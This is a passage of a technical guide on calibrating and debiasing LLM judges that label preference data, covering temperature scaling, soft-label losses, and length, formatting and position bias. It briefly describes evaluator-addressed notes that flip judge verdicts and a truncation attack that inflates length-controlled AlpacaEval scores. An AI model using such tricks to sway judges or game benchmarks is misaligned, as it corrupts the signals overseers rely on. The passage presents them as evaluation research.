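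Calibration may be only part of the explanation. The preference model also learned from human choices about helpfulness, and clamping only the harmlessness labels gives those choices more weight in the final reward. That alone could make the assistant less extreme, even if every harmlessness verdict were correct. An experiment that shrank both kinds of label equally could have tested this, but Bai and colleagues don't report one.

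### Where the assumption of calibration comes from

Bai and colleagues expected well-calibrated labels because of Kadavath and colleagues' findings on pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the possible answers with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Bai's query closely matched these conditions, with lettered options, worked examples and a large pretrained judge.

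Kadavath's questions had correct answers, however, while "which response is less harmful?" often has none that everyone would accept. The models were also worse at judging text they had written. Without worked examples, the probabilities they gave that their own answers were true were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. An option such as "neither response is better" might be subject to the same bias.

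Reinforcement learning can break a pretrained model's calibration because it concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked very badly calibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86, largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways a temperature can't fix, and developers now use far more of it than in 2022.

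### How overconfident are newer judges?

Landesberg compared the judge's token probabilities with the probabilities it stated when asked, using 490 pairs. The token probabilities were mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the group with the lowest token probabilities, the average for response A was 3%, but A won 31% of the time. The stated probabilities were better calibrated, with an average error of 0.12 across the groups, against 0.27 for the token probabilities. This average weights all groups equally, regardless of size, so it isn't directly comparable with an ECE. The stated probabilities were also badly off in places. In one group they averaged 69% for A, but A won only 46% of the time.

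A judge can be highly confident in two verdicts that contradict each other. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied judges that compare the relevance of search results and found that 24% to 45% of verdicts changed when the order of the results was swapped. In about three quarters of those cases, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. If these confidences are read as label probabilities, they imply a position term of at least 2.9 in the additive model. The judges were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so rescaling the confidence could not have separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Averaging over the two orders does help with the contradictory pairs.

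*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calculated the standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers when it chose between two responses, coded as 0 and 1. On one benchmark, the standard deviation averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. A judge that answered every question with 90% confidence would score 0.30, so GPT-4o was very confident even without reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget can raise a model's confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, but limits the claim to small models and tasks built around reasoning traps.

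Reasoning doesn't always make calibration worse. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) asked judges for a verdict and a probability, and GPT-5.6 had an ECE of 0.075 without reasoning and 0.038 with it. Claude Opus 5.5, which also reasoned, was the most accurate judge on several benchmarks but had an ECE of 0.087. Asking the judge for a number after it has reasoned seems to avoid some of the collapse that Bai and colleagues saw, but this may not hold for a new judge.

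### Temperature scaling on an anchor set

A developer can measure and correct the judge's overconfidence using an anchor set, a small collection of pairs with trusted labels. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the anchor set.

Suppose all the judge's labels are 0.99 or 0.01, and it is right on 160 of 200 anchor pairs, or 80%. The best temperature turns 0.99 into 0.80, so T is 4.6 / 1.39, or about 3.3. For this judge, temperature scaling is the same as clamping to 20–80%, except that the limits come from the anchor pairs. The methods differ when the judge's confidence varies. At the same temperature, 0.9 becomes 0.66, 0.99 becomes 0.80 and 0.999 becomes 0.89, whereas the clamp would turn all three into 0.80.

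Temperature scaling shrinks the judge's biases and its real preferences by the same factor, so it should come after averaging over the two orders. It also doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so a judge that assigns higher probabilities to its wrong verdicts than to its correct ones will still do so after scaling.

### Sampling and reading more of the judge's answer

Another remedy for a judge that reasons is to have it reason several times and average the results. In one test, Bai and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five samples, which slightly increased accuracy. They noted that soft labels with reasoning would require several samples for each pair.

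Averaging five sampled verdicts gives a coarse label when each verdict is nearly certain. If the judge would choose A on 80% of attempts, all five verdicts agree about a third of the time, making the label 0 or 1 again. These errors average out over many pairs, but a judge that misreads the principle the same way every time will give five identical verdicts, and the label will imply complete certainty. Because sampling measures only the judge's consistency, the labels may still need temperature scaling.

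When a judge rates each response separately, the program can use the probability-weighted average rating, as Jeong and colleagues did on LLMBar. Wang, Zhang and Choi found such averages more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because they break ties. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the better response in 72% of those ties. The labels also came closer to human opinion. When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, the mean squared error against the average of several people's votes fell from 0.145 to 0.097.

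Wang and colleagues found that dropping the reasoning usually improved averaged ratings, because the judge's probabilities stayed more spread out across the possible ratings. For direct choices between two responses, the effect depended on the judge. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on one benchmark, but the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on another. A weak judge may need the reasoning to get the verdict right, in which case the developer has to recover the uncertainty some other way.

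*Calibrating LLM Judges* describes one method, which estimates the judge's uncertainty from its internal activations using a linear probe, a simple formula trained to minimise the Brier score. The method works on judges that reason and needs no extra samples, but it requires access to the activations.

Developers can also use the probabilities to decide which labels to keep. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the judge's probability over both response orders, converts it into an uncertainty score, and sets a threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen level. With a limit of 10%, the measured error rate was 9.7–9.9%. The guarantee assumes that new pairs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, an assumption that becomes doubtful as the assistant changes during training. The filter also tends to reject close pairs, which harms the preference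 model in the same way as dropping pairs whose verdicts flip.

### Losses built for soft labels

Some developers skip the preference model and train the assistant directly on labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). A response's score is then based on how much likelier the assistant has become to write it than the original model was. For a label p of at least 0.5 and a score gap g in favour of the preferred response, three versions of the loss are:

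- ordinary DPO, which uses hard labels: −ln σ(g)
- conservative DPO: −p × ln σ(g) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(g))
- geometric DPO: −ln σ((2p − 1) × g)

Conservative DPO uses the same cross-entropy loss as the preference model, so its target gap is also the logit of p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduced the geometric version. Its factor, 2p − 1, is 0.98 for a label of 0.99, 0.6 for 0.8, 0.2 for 0.6 and zero for a tie. Doubtful pairs therefore have little influence, but the loss sets no point at which the gap should stop growing.

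The experiments used PaLM 2-L to judge each pair of responses in both orders. On standard preference datasets, its labels were concentrated between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers had to create more closely matched pairs to get a useful range of soft labels. When the trained models' plans for everyday tasks were compared with GPT-4's, geometric DPO won 72.4% of the comparisons, ordinary DPO 66.2% and conservative DPO 35.7%. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, against PaLM 2-L's responses, the three win rates were much closer, at 77.7%, 75.4% and 75.0%. PaLM 2-L both labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences.

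Conservative DPO's poor result seems to contradict Bai's finding that soft labels help, but conservative DPO was also the best of the three, on average, at predicting the judge's labels. Ordinary DPO's prediction accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar kinds of pairs to 61.6% on pairs with GPT-4 responses and 66.3% on pairs with GPT-3.5 responses. Evidently, the loss that produces the model that best predicts preferences isn't always the one that produces the model that writes the best responses. A separate preference model only has to predict, so ordinary cross-entropy with soft labels is still a sensible choice there.

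### Typed decision models

Developers can use a typed decision model, which is built to produce probabilities, as the judge. It takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, A or B, or a rating, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. TypeSafe released the first prominent one, Jev, on September 15, 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that TypeSafe calls Jev's training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" but hasn't disclosed the architecture, data or reward. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and sometimes returns 1.00, so a program has to cap that value before calculating a logit. Many competitors are ordinary language models fine-tuned to return probabilities.

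Some are very well calibrated. Subramanian tested 14 of them on established benchmarks, and Jev 1.14 had an expected calibration error of 0.019, lower than any of the text-generating judges. Well-calibrated confidence is useful for dividing work between judges. On LLMBar, sending only the least certain 17% of pairs to Claude Opus 5.5 matched the accuracy of using Opus on every pair.

The results are weaker on preference data. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models on 439 pairs from datasets made for preference training. Their ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, and Jev 1.13 scored 0.08. Solar Decide was 90% confident on average but right on 67% of the pairs. Some of this error may come from the datasets, where the rejected response is occasionally as good as the preferred one. Subramanian's figure may also make calibration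 look better than it is, because it pools several benchmarks, and overconfidence on one can offset underconfidence on another.

Better-calibrated models weren't consistently less biased. Lukassen and colleagues ran twelve bias tests on eight models. Each model failed between three and eight tests, and all of them had a position bias. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made the responses less clear. Text-generating judges from 2026 did no better. Across the eight models, the correlation between calibration error and bias was weak and changed direction between datasets. Subramanian found something similar with notes addressed to the evaluator. Adding a note to the wrong response reversed 23% of the correct verdicts by Jev, the best-calibrated model, but none by DReX-Max, whose expected calibration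 error was slightly higher.

Low confidence gives some warning of bias. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 30% of the verdicts below 60% confidence flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%. But an emotional tone on the better response flipped about half of even the most confident verdicts. In the tests of position, tone, citations and claimed popularity, a typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. Such shifts don't change a hard label, but moving a soft label from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the target gap from 1.39 to 2.20.

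Getting the same answer to a repeated query doesn't guarantee a reliable label either. Perplexity Decider almost never changed its choice when Agrawal and Mamidi repeated a query, but it did on 40% of pairs when they swapped made-up claims about which of two jokes readers preferred. They also asked Clef Flash, a model from Cloudflare, which response was more helpful and, in a separate query, which was less helpful. On 68% of pairs, it gave the same answer to both questions. A developer whose principles sometimes ask for the better response and sometimes for the worse one should test for this before trusting any of the labels.

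A calibrated judge can still be biased, because calibration is an average over many verdicts and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts at 70% confidence. In 500 of them it picks the longer response and is right 60% of the time, and in the other 500 it picks the shorter one and is right 80% of the time. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But the right labels would have been 0.6 and 0.8. The program uses 0.7 for both, which sets a target gap of 0.85. The gap should have been 0.41 when the judge picked the longer response and 1.39 when it picked the shorter one. A preference model trained on these labels learns to overvalue length.

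A developer can catch this by measuring calibration separately for verdicts that favour the longer and the shorter response, and likewise for position or any other feature that might matter. Each group needs enough anchor pairs to reveal a difference. With 100 verdicts in a group and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the 20-point difference in this example would show up clearly, but a 5-point difference would not.

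## Preference for longer and more formatted answers

Swapping the order of the responses cancels position bias but not a preference for length. The same response is longer in both orders, so it gets any credit the judge gives for length both times.

Suppose the better response has a quality advantage of D = 0.5, but the worse one gains 0.8 for being longer. Averaging the logits from the two orders removes the position term but leaves 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the label favours the worse response.

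Xu and colleagues studied five judges that favoured elaborate answers. Each judge compared 30 answers in pairs, and the researchers ranked the answers by the results. On average, the top five included 61% of the five best answers. Taking a majority vote over both orders of each pair, the usual remedy for position bias, left the figure at 61%. Correcting for length raised it to 85%.

### Length, substance and formatting

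A longer answer can differ from a shorter one in several ways:

- raw length, meaning the number of words, including filler
- added substance, meaning more correct and relevant content
- apparent substance, meaning wording that sounds informed but adds no facts
- formatting, such as lists, headings and bold type, which models usually write in markdown (plain-text symbols that a chat program displays as formatting)

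Most principles should reward added substance, at least up to a point. Empty elaboration, markdown and obvious filler are usually irrelevant to the principle, and judges don't treat them alike. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with identical facts, it always chose the version with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses, and always chose markdown over plain text. But obvious filler counted against an answer. A developer who tests a judge by padding answers with repeated sentences could therefore miss a consistent bias toward empty elaboration.

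### Early evidence from preference labels

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) studied how answer length affects the preferences of an AI judge used in place of human labellers. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, one of them for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a draw unless it picked the same answer twice. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer on all three prompts, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Its preference varied smoothly with the difference in length for two prompts but erratically for the third, which suggests that no single formula for the effect of length would fit every prompt.

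The longer blog posts may simply have been better. To check, Saito and colleagues turned to the conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for its helpful and harmless assistant. Where the crowdworkers had chosen the longer answer, GPT-4 usually agreed. Where they had chosen the shorter one, it agreed much less often. The researchers defined verbosity bias as the difference between two disagreement rates:

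verbosity bias = disagreement when people chose the shorter answer − disagreement when people chose the longer answer

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, where zero is meant to indicate no bias.

These scores probably overstate the bias. In an invented example, the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and the crowdworkers and the judge each identify the better answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. The judge disagrees with the crowdworkers on 42% of pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 26% where they chose the longer one. The difference gives the judge a score of 0.16, even though it has no length bias. This happens because, when longer answers are usually better, a human vote for the shorter one is more likely to be a mistake. Anthropic's human labels were noisy enough for this to matter, though the effect is unlikely to explain all of a score as high as 0.428.

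The measure also does not account for the size of the length difference. Saito and colleagues recommend plotting agreement against that difference as well. They also point out that, unlike attributes such as race or gender, which a fair decision should ignore, length can legitimately affect how useful an answer is.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks chat models by comparing their answers with those of a baseline model on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction to a version in which GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. In that version, a model could raise its score just by writing more. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

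Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict:

logit = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term is the general difference in quality between the two models. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge favors longer answers. The tanh function is S-shaped and levels off at 1, so a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three counts as 0.995. After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

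With this correction, the concise version of the baseline model scored 41.9% and the detailed version scored 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while several open models that wrote long answers fell. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Not all of the original swing was bias. Asking for more detail can add real information to an answer, and a very concise answer can leave out something the reader needs. The regression removes the advantage that comes from this information along with the advantage that comes from bias. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the goal is to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

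The correction also created a new weakness. An attacker can cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where the model clearly beats the baseline at a similar length. The regression then attributes the losses to the answers' short length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. Doing this to a set of GPT-4 answers raised their score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

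This regression can't be applied directly to preference labels, because it gives each model one quality term for all 805 answers. Those answers vary in length, so the regression can show whether the model wins more often when it writes more. A preference label requires a quality estimate for each response. If the same assistant wrote both responses, the model and instruction terms are zero, so setting the length term to zero as well would make every label 0.5.

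### Lists and other formatting

Studies of judge bias usually begin with a list of suspected biases. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, for example, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve potential biases by making controlled changes to the material. In *Auditing the Judge*, Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026) instead started with cases where judges disagreed with people and searched them for features that might explain the disagreement. They then took cases where judges and people had agreed, rewrote an answer to add one of these features, and checked whether the judge's preference changed.

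EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that researchers drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between people and models from five public datasets. The table shows how often, on average, rewriting reversed the verdict.

| Feature of the rewritten answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
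| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrites. In separate tests on held-out cases, it reversed 36.6% when the length of an answer changed.

Some of these reversals may be justified, because turning an answer into a comprehensive list may add content as well as bullet points. Even a neutral paraphrase would probably reverse some close verdicts. The ranking of the features is therefore more informative than the absolute rates, and lists rank well above tone and jargon.

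The researchers also used a regression to subtract the estimated effects from the judge's verdicts, without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts the biases had caused.

Another way to test for a formatting preference is to put the formatting on the wrong answer, so that there is no doubt which response is better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) does this with 500 maths problems in which the wrong answer has typeset equations, step headings and labels, while the right answer is plain text. In *Judging the Judges*, a comparison of nine debiasing strategies, style bias ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across five judges, far above position bias.

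Formatting is easier to remove than length. A program can convert both responses to plain text before it builds the feedback query, which prevents the judge from rewarding bold type, and then store the label with the original responses. Some structure will survive, since a list is still recognisable without its bullet points, and the conversion can damage tables and code. Converting to plain text is also the wrong choice if the principle concerns readability.

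### Fifteen judges and the same facts

Xu and colleagues built answers whose quality they could calculate. Each answer gave an overview of the Moon in six statements, drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. Its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half of the answers listed the statements plainly. In the other half, each statement ended with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information. The researchers assigned the clauses so that elaboration was almost uncorrelated with quality.

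A pool of 30 answers contained five that were fully correct. The judge compared every pair in both orders and was asked which answer was more accurate and complete. In the table, c is the extra logit that an elaborate answer gets. The last two columns give the share of the five fully correct answers that a ranking put in its top five, first without and then with a correction for elaboration.

| Judge | Pools | c | Uncorrected | Corrected |
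|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | +0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | +0.44 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 100% | 100% |
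| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 86% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

The preference for elaboration is strongest in cheap judges and small or absent in expensive ones. More comparisons didn't help the cheap judges, because their uncorrected rankings converged on the wrong answers. The correction also worked on a second topic, Python and basic algorithms, where it raised Llama's result from 46% to 72%.

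A perfect score doesn't prove that a judge has no preference for elaboration. The fully correct answers led the rest by a clear margin, so a small bias couldn't displace them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked all its pools correctly even though its c of 0.46 would move a label from 0.50 to 0.61 when two responses are equally good. Several of the strongest judges were also scored on only one to three pools.

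The values of c are better for comparing judges than for predicting verdicts. A c of 0.98 implies that GPT-4o-mini would choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers 73% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time in the direct test with identical facts.

Other evidence on newer judges is mixed. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank answers against the clauses of a constitution from a panel of the US public. The longer answer won 53.7% of the 149,290 pairs implied by the rankings, an advantage of only 0.15 logits. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases, including length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

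Some judges tend to favor shorter answers, as Claude Haiku 4.5 does in the table. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* reports that the answers its judges picked were on average shorter than the rejected ones in 17 of 22 content tasks, including translation, and longer in the other five, including summarization. These are a vendor's own figures, and they don't show whether the judges preferred brevity or the better answers happened to be shorter. A developer who assumes that every judge rewards length could correct for length in the wrong direction.

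### Why comparisons can't separate length from quality

Xu and colleagues prove that no number of verdicts on responses of different lengths can reveal how much credit the judge gives for length. Write q for the quality of a response, x for its length and c for the credit per unit of length. If q rises by δ × x for every response and c falls by δ, the two changes cancel in every comparison, so the verdicts can't identify the true values.

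Suppose response A has 300 words, response B has 100, and A leads by 1.0 after order swapping has removed the position term. If c is the effect of each extra hundred words, the lead equals A's advantage in quality plus 2c. Infinitely many combinations of quality advantage and c give a lead of 1.0.

| Credit per 100 words (c) | A's lead from length | A's lead in quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
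| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Response A is better in the top row, the two responses are equal in the middle row, and B is better in the bottom row. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases, with a label of 0.73 for A.

Adding more responses doesn't help, because each one brings its own unknown quality.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the proof on 48 pools of real verdicts. They moved c up and down by as much as 1, refitted every quality, and measured how much worse the model fitted the data. The loss of fit was 0.0000 nats (units of log-likelihood) in every pool. A loss of about 2 nats would normally count as evidence against a value. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change the result.

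Adding judges has a similar limit. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proved that, in a simple model of a judging panel, the scores alone can't show whether the judges agree because an answer is good or because they share a preference for something like length. Both results assume no outside knowledge of quality. A developer who has trusted labels or controls what the judge reads can do better.

### When a length correction does harm

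Software that fits the additive model to a judge's verdicts still returns a value for c. It does so by adding a prior, a built-in preference for coefficients and qualities close to zero, which selects one of the equally good solutions. To see which one, call q + cx the apparent quality of a response. If the prior on c is weak, the estimate is roughly the slope of apparent quality against length:

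estimated c ≈ true c + slope of true quality against length

The estimate is right if quality is unrelated to length, but if longer answers really are better, the program counts that improvement as bias. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 too much credit per 100 words, and true quality rises by 0.3 per 100 words. The program subtracts 0.8, so the corrected labels penalise useful detail by 0.3 per 100 words.

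The answers about the Moon suited the correction because Xu and colleagues had made elaboration unrelated to quality. In simulations, they gradually raised the correlation between the two. The benefit of correcting shrank steadily and then turned into harm. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 with a weak length bias to 0.60 with a very strong one. It was also 0.22 when the pool had only 15 answers, compared with 0.52 when it had 60. The researchers warn against using any of these numbers as a threshold on a new task.

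The same reversal appears in real data. In one of LLMBar's sets of misleading pairs, the right response was longer in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer one in 40%. Correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the model's preference for length matched the right answers, the correction changed almost nothing. Xu and colleagues fitted this correction using the right answers, so the improvement shows what is possible with trusted labels and may not be achievable from the model's verdicts alone.

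On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to score higher. Correcting for length without trusted labels reduced the share of top summaries identified, from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, the share of top answers identified fell from 58% to 52%. Nectar is weaker evidence because its reference rankings came from GPT-4, which is known to favor longer answers. The correction may have removed a length bias that those rankings shared.

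### Showing the same content at two lengths

One way to isolate the effect of length is to give the judge a long and a short version of the same answer. If both versions have the same quality, the quality terms cancel, leaving only the length term and k. Asking the judge in both orders then removes k.

To continue the example, a developer writes a 100-word version of response A that keeps everything of value, and the judge compares it with the 300-word original. The long version leads by an average of 0.8 across the two orders, or 0.4 for each extra 100 words. Length therefore accounts for 0.8 of response A's original 1.0 lead over B. Removing that leaves a lead of 0.2, which lowers the label from 0.73 to 0.55.

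One answer isn't enough to determine c, since a real judge's credit for length will vary between answers. Xu and colleagues wrote each answer in a plain and an elaborate version and set the program to treat both versions as equal in quality. Moving c across the same range then changed the fit by 10.8 nats on average with eight such answers, and by 172.7 with 40. When the program analysed the same verdicts without information on which versions were paired, the change was again zero.

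The estimate of c depends on how the responses are rewritten. Xu and colleagues knew their extra clauses were empty because they had written them to be. An ordinary 300-word answer, however, may lose an example or a warning when a model cuts it to 100 words. The judge would then be right to prefer the original, but the estimate would count that preference as bias. The rewrites should also differ from the originals in the same ways that the assistant's responses differ from each other. If c is measured by adding empty elaboration, it may be far too high for responses that differ mainly in how many examples they give, and it could be negative if the judge penalises filler.

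Shin and Sala used the same idea for panels of small open judges. A program or a model changes the formatting, length or position of a sample of responses, and automatic checks reject rewrites that alter content such as numbers or claims. The shifts in the judges' scores show which patterns of agreement depend on presentation, and those patterns are given less weight. The method beat the best competing method on 11 of 12 datasets, improving accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points.

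### Checking the correction on an anchor set

The other option is to test whether a correction helps before relying on it. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the corrected and uncorrected verdicts with an anchor set, and using the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones.

The test of the rule covered five judges and 60 pools, with 100 random anchor sets per pool. The correction would help in some pools, where elaboration was irrelevant to quality, and do harm in others, where elaboration reflected real quality.

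| Anchor labels | Used the correction where it helps | Used it where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions |
| 10 | 34% | none |
| 20 | 49% | none |
| 40 | 59% | none |
| 60 | 51% | none |

The rule rarely does harm, but even with 40 anchors it left the bias in place in about 40% of the cases it should have corrected. It made no harmful errors in 60 pools, though the researchers estimate that the true rate could be as high as 6%.

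Forty anchor labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as judging one pool with GPT-4o-mini. The result can be reused for later batches from the same judge on the same kind of task, so the extra cost per batch soon becomes small. A different kind of task needs a new check, because length may matter more in a summary than in a refusal.

Anchor labels need to come from a source that doesn't share the bias. If a strong judge favors lists, its labels will tend to agree with those of a weaker judge that also favors lists, and the check will then reject a needed correction. Human labels carry some of the same risk, since earlier work cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that rich formatting sways people too. Annotators who apply the written principle to plain-text versions of the responses are a safer source than people who pick the answer they prefer. Plain text removes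 the formatting, but annotators can still see which response is longer, so the anchor set should include pairs where the shorter response is clearly better under the principle.

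## Combining several principles, prompts or judges

Anchor labels from a strong judge can't expose a bias that both judges share, and combining verdicts has the same limit. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between verdicts, so the errors it can fix depend on what the developer varies.

| What varies | Errors that can average out | Errors that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the principle | Quirks of one phrasing | Position, option label, length |
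| Prompt template | Effects of one layout, one set of option names or one set of worked examples | Length, misreadings of the principle |
| Repeated samples | Randomness in the judge's answers | Everything systematic |
| Judges from one family | Quirks of one size or version | Habits from shared training |
| Judges from several families | Biases that point in different directions | Biases common to most models |

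### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose each verdict is the right answer plus an error. The errors have variance v, and any two of them have correlation r. The mean of n verdicts then has an error variance of

v × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The formula, rv + (1 − r)v/n, comes from adding n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, then dividing by n². With v = 1, r = 0.5 and n = 5, it gives 0.6, so five calls remove 40% of the variance. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so no number of calls can bring the total below 0.5.

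Dividing v by this variance gives n / (1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative.

| Correlation r | 3 verdicts | 5 verdicts | 10 verdicts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A constant bias isn't part of this variance, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If every judge scores the longer response 0.8 too high, their average is also 0.8 too high.

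Majority voting can even strengthen a shared bias, because adding votes makes the judge's more likely answer win more often, even when that answer is wrong. In the earlier example, the judge has a position term of k = 1.5 and the better response has D = 0.5. When the better response comes second, the judge picks it 27% of the time. With a majority vote over three independent samples, that falls to 18%. Averaged over both orders, the rate of picking the first-shown response rises from 81% to 89%.

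As with order swapping, a developer training a preference model may do better to use the extra calls to label new pairs. If verdicts on the same pair correlate at r = 0.5, five of them provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Several calls per pair make more sense for anchor sets and for rewards during reinforcement learning, where individual verdicts matter.

### Several principles

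Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, because asking about all 16 for every pair would have taken 16 times as many queries. Each label carries the quirks of one wording, and the preference model averages across wordings later. They reported that sampling principles this way made their preference models more robust, but the finding is qualitative.

Mixing principles averages out noise, but it can also combine judgments of different qualities. For example, a flat refusal may win under "choose the less harmful response" and lose under "choose the response a thoughtful friend would give". Those labels disagree because the criteria differ, not because either label is wrong, and their average is a compromise the developer may or may not want. To remove only the effect of wording, the developer should use paraphrases of one principle.

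Under the additive model, a developer could also counter position bias by wording some principles so that the judge picks the worse response, then having the program flip those labels. If the judge leans towards the first position by the same amount under both wordings, k counts against the first response in the flipped labels, and an even mix of the two wordings cancels it. A judge such as Clef Flash, which often named the same response as both more and less helpful, would produce mostly contradictory labels under this scheme, though the developer would notice them.

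### Prompts and repeated samples

Changing the format between calls usually works better than repeating the same call, as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found when they varied the order of a rubric.

Repeating a query still helps when the judge reasons before answering, because its reasoning can differ each time. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe single verdicts from such judges as noisy. They also criticise the common ways of combining samples, including majority voting, as inconsistent when the judge can call a tie. For example, if eight samples contain three votes for A, three ties and two votes for B, the right label isn't obvious. Their method fits Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for ties, to the counts from all the samples.

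There is some evidence that the model is the best thing to vary. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* built every group of three judge designs for rating sentiment and toxicity. Each design combined a model, a rating scale and a level of detail in the prompt. Groups that had to contain three different models reduced bias more than groups that could use a model twice.

### Panels of judges

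*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less favouritism towards any one family's answers.

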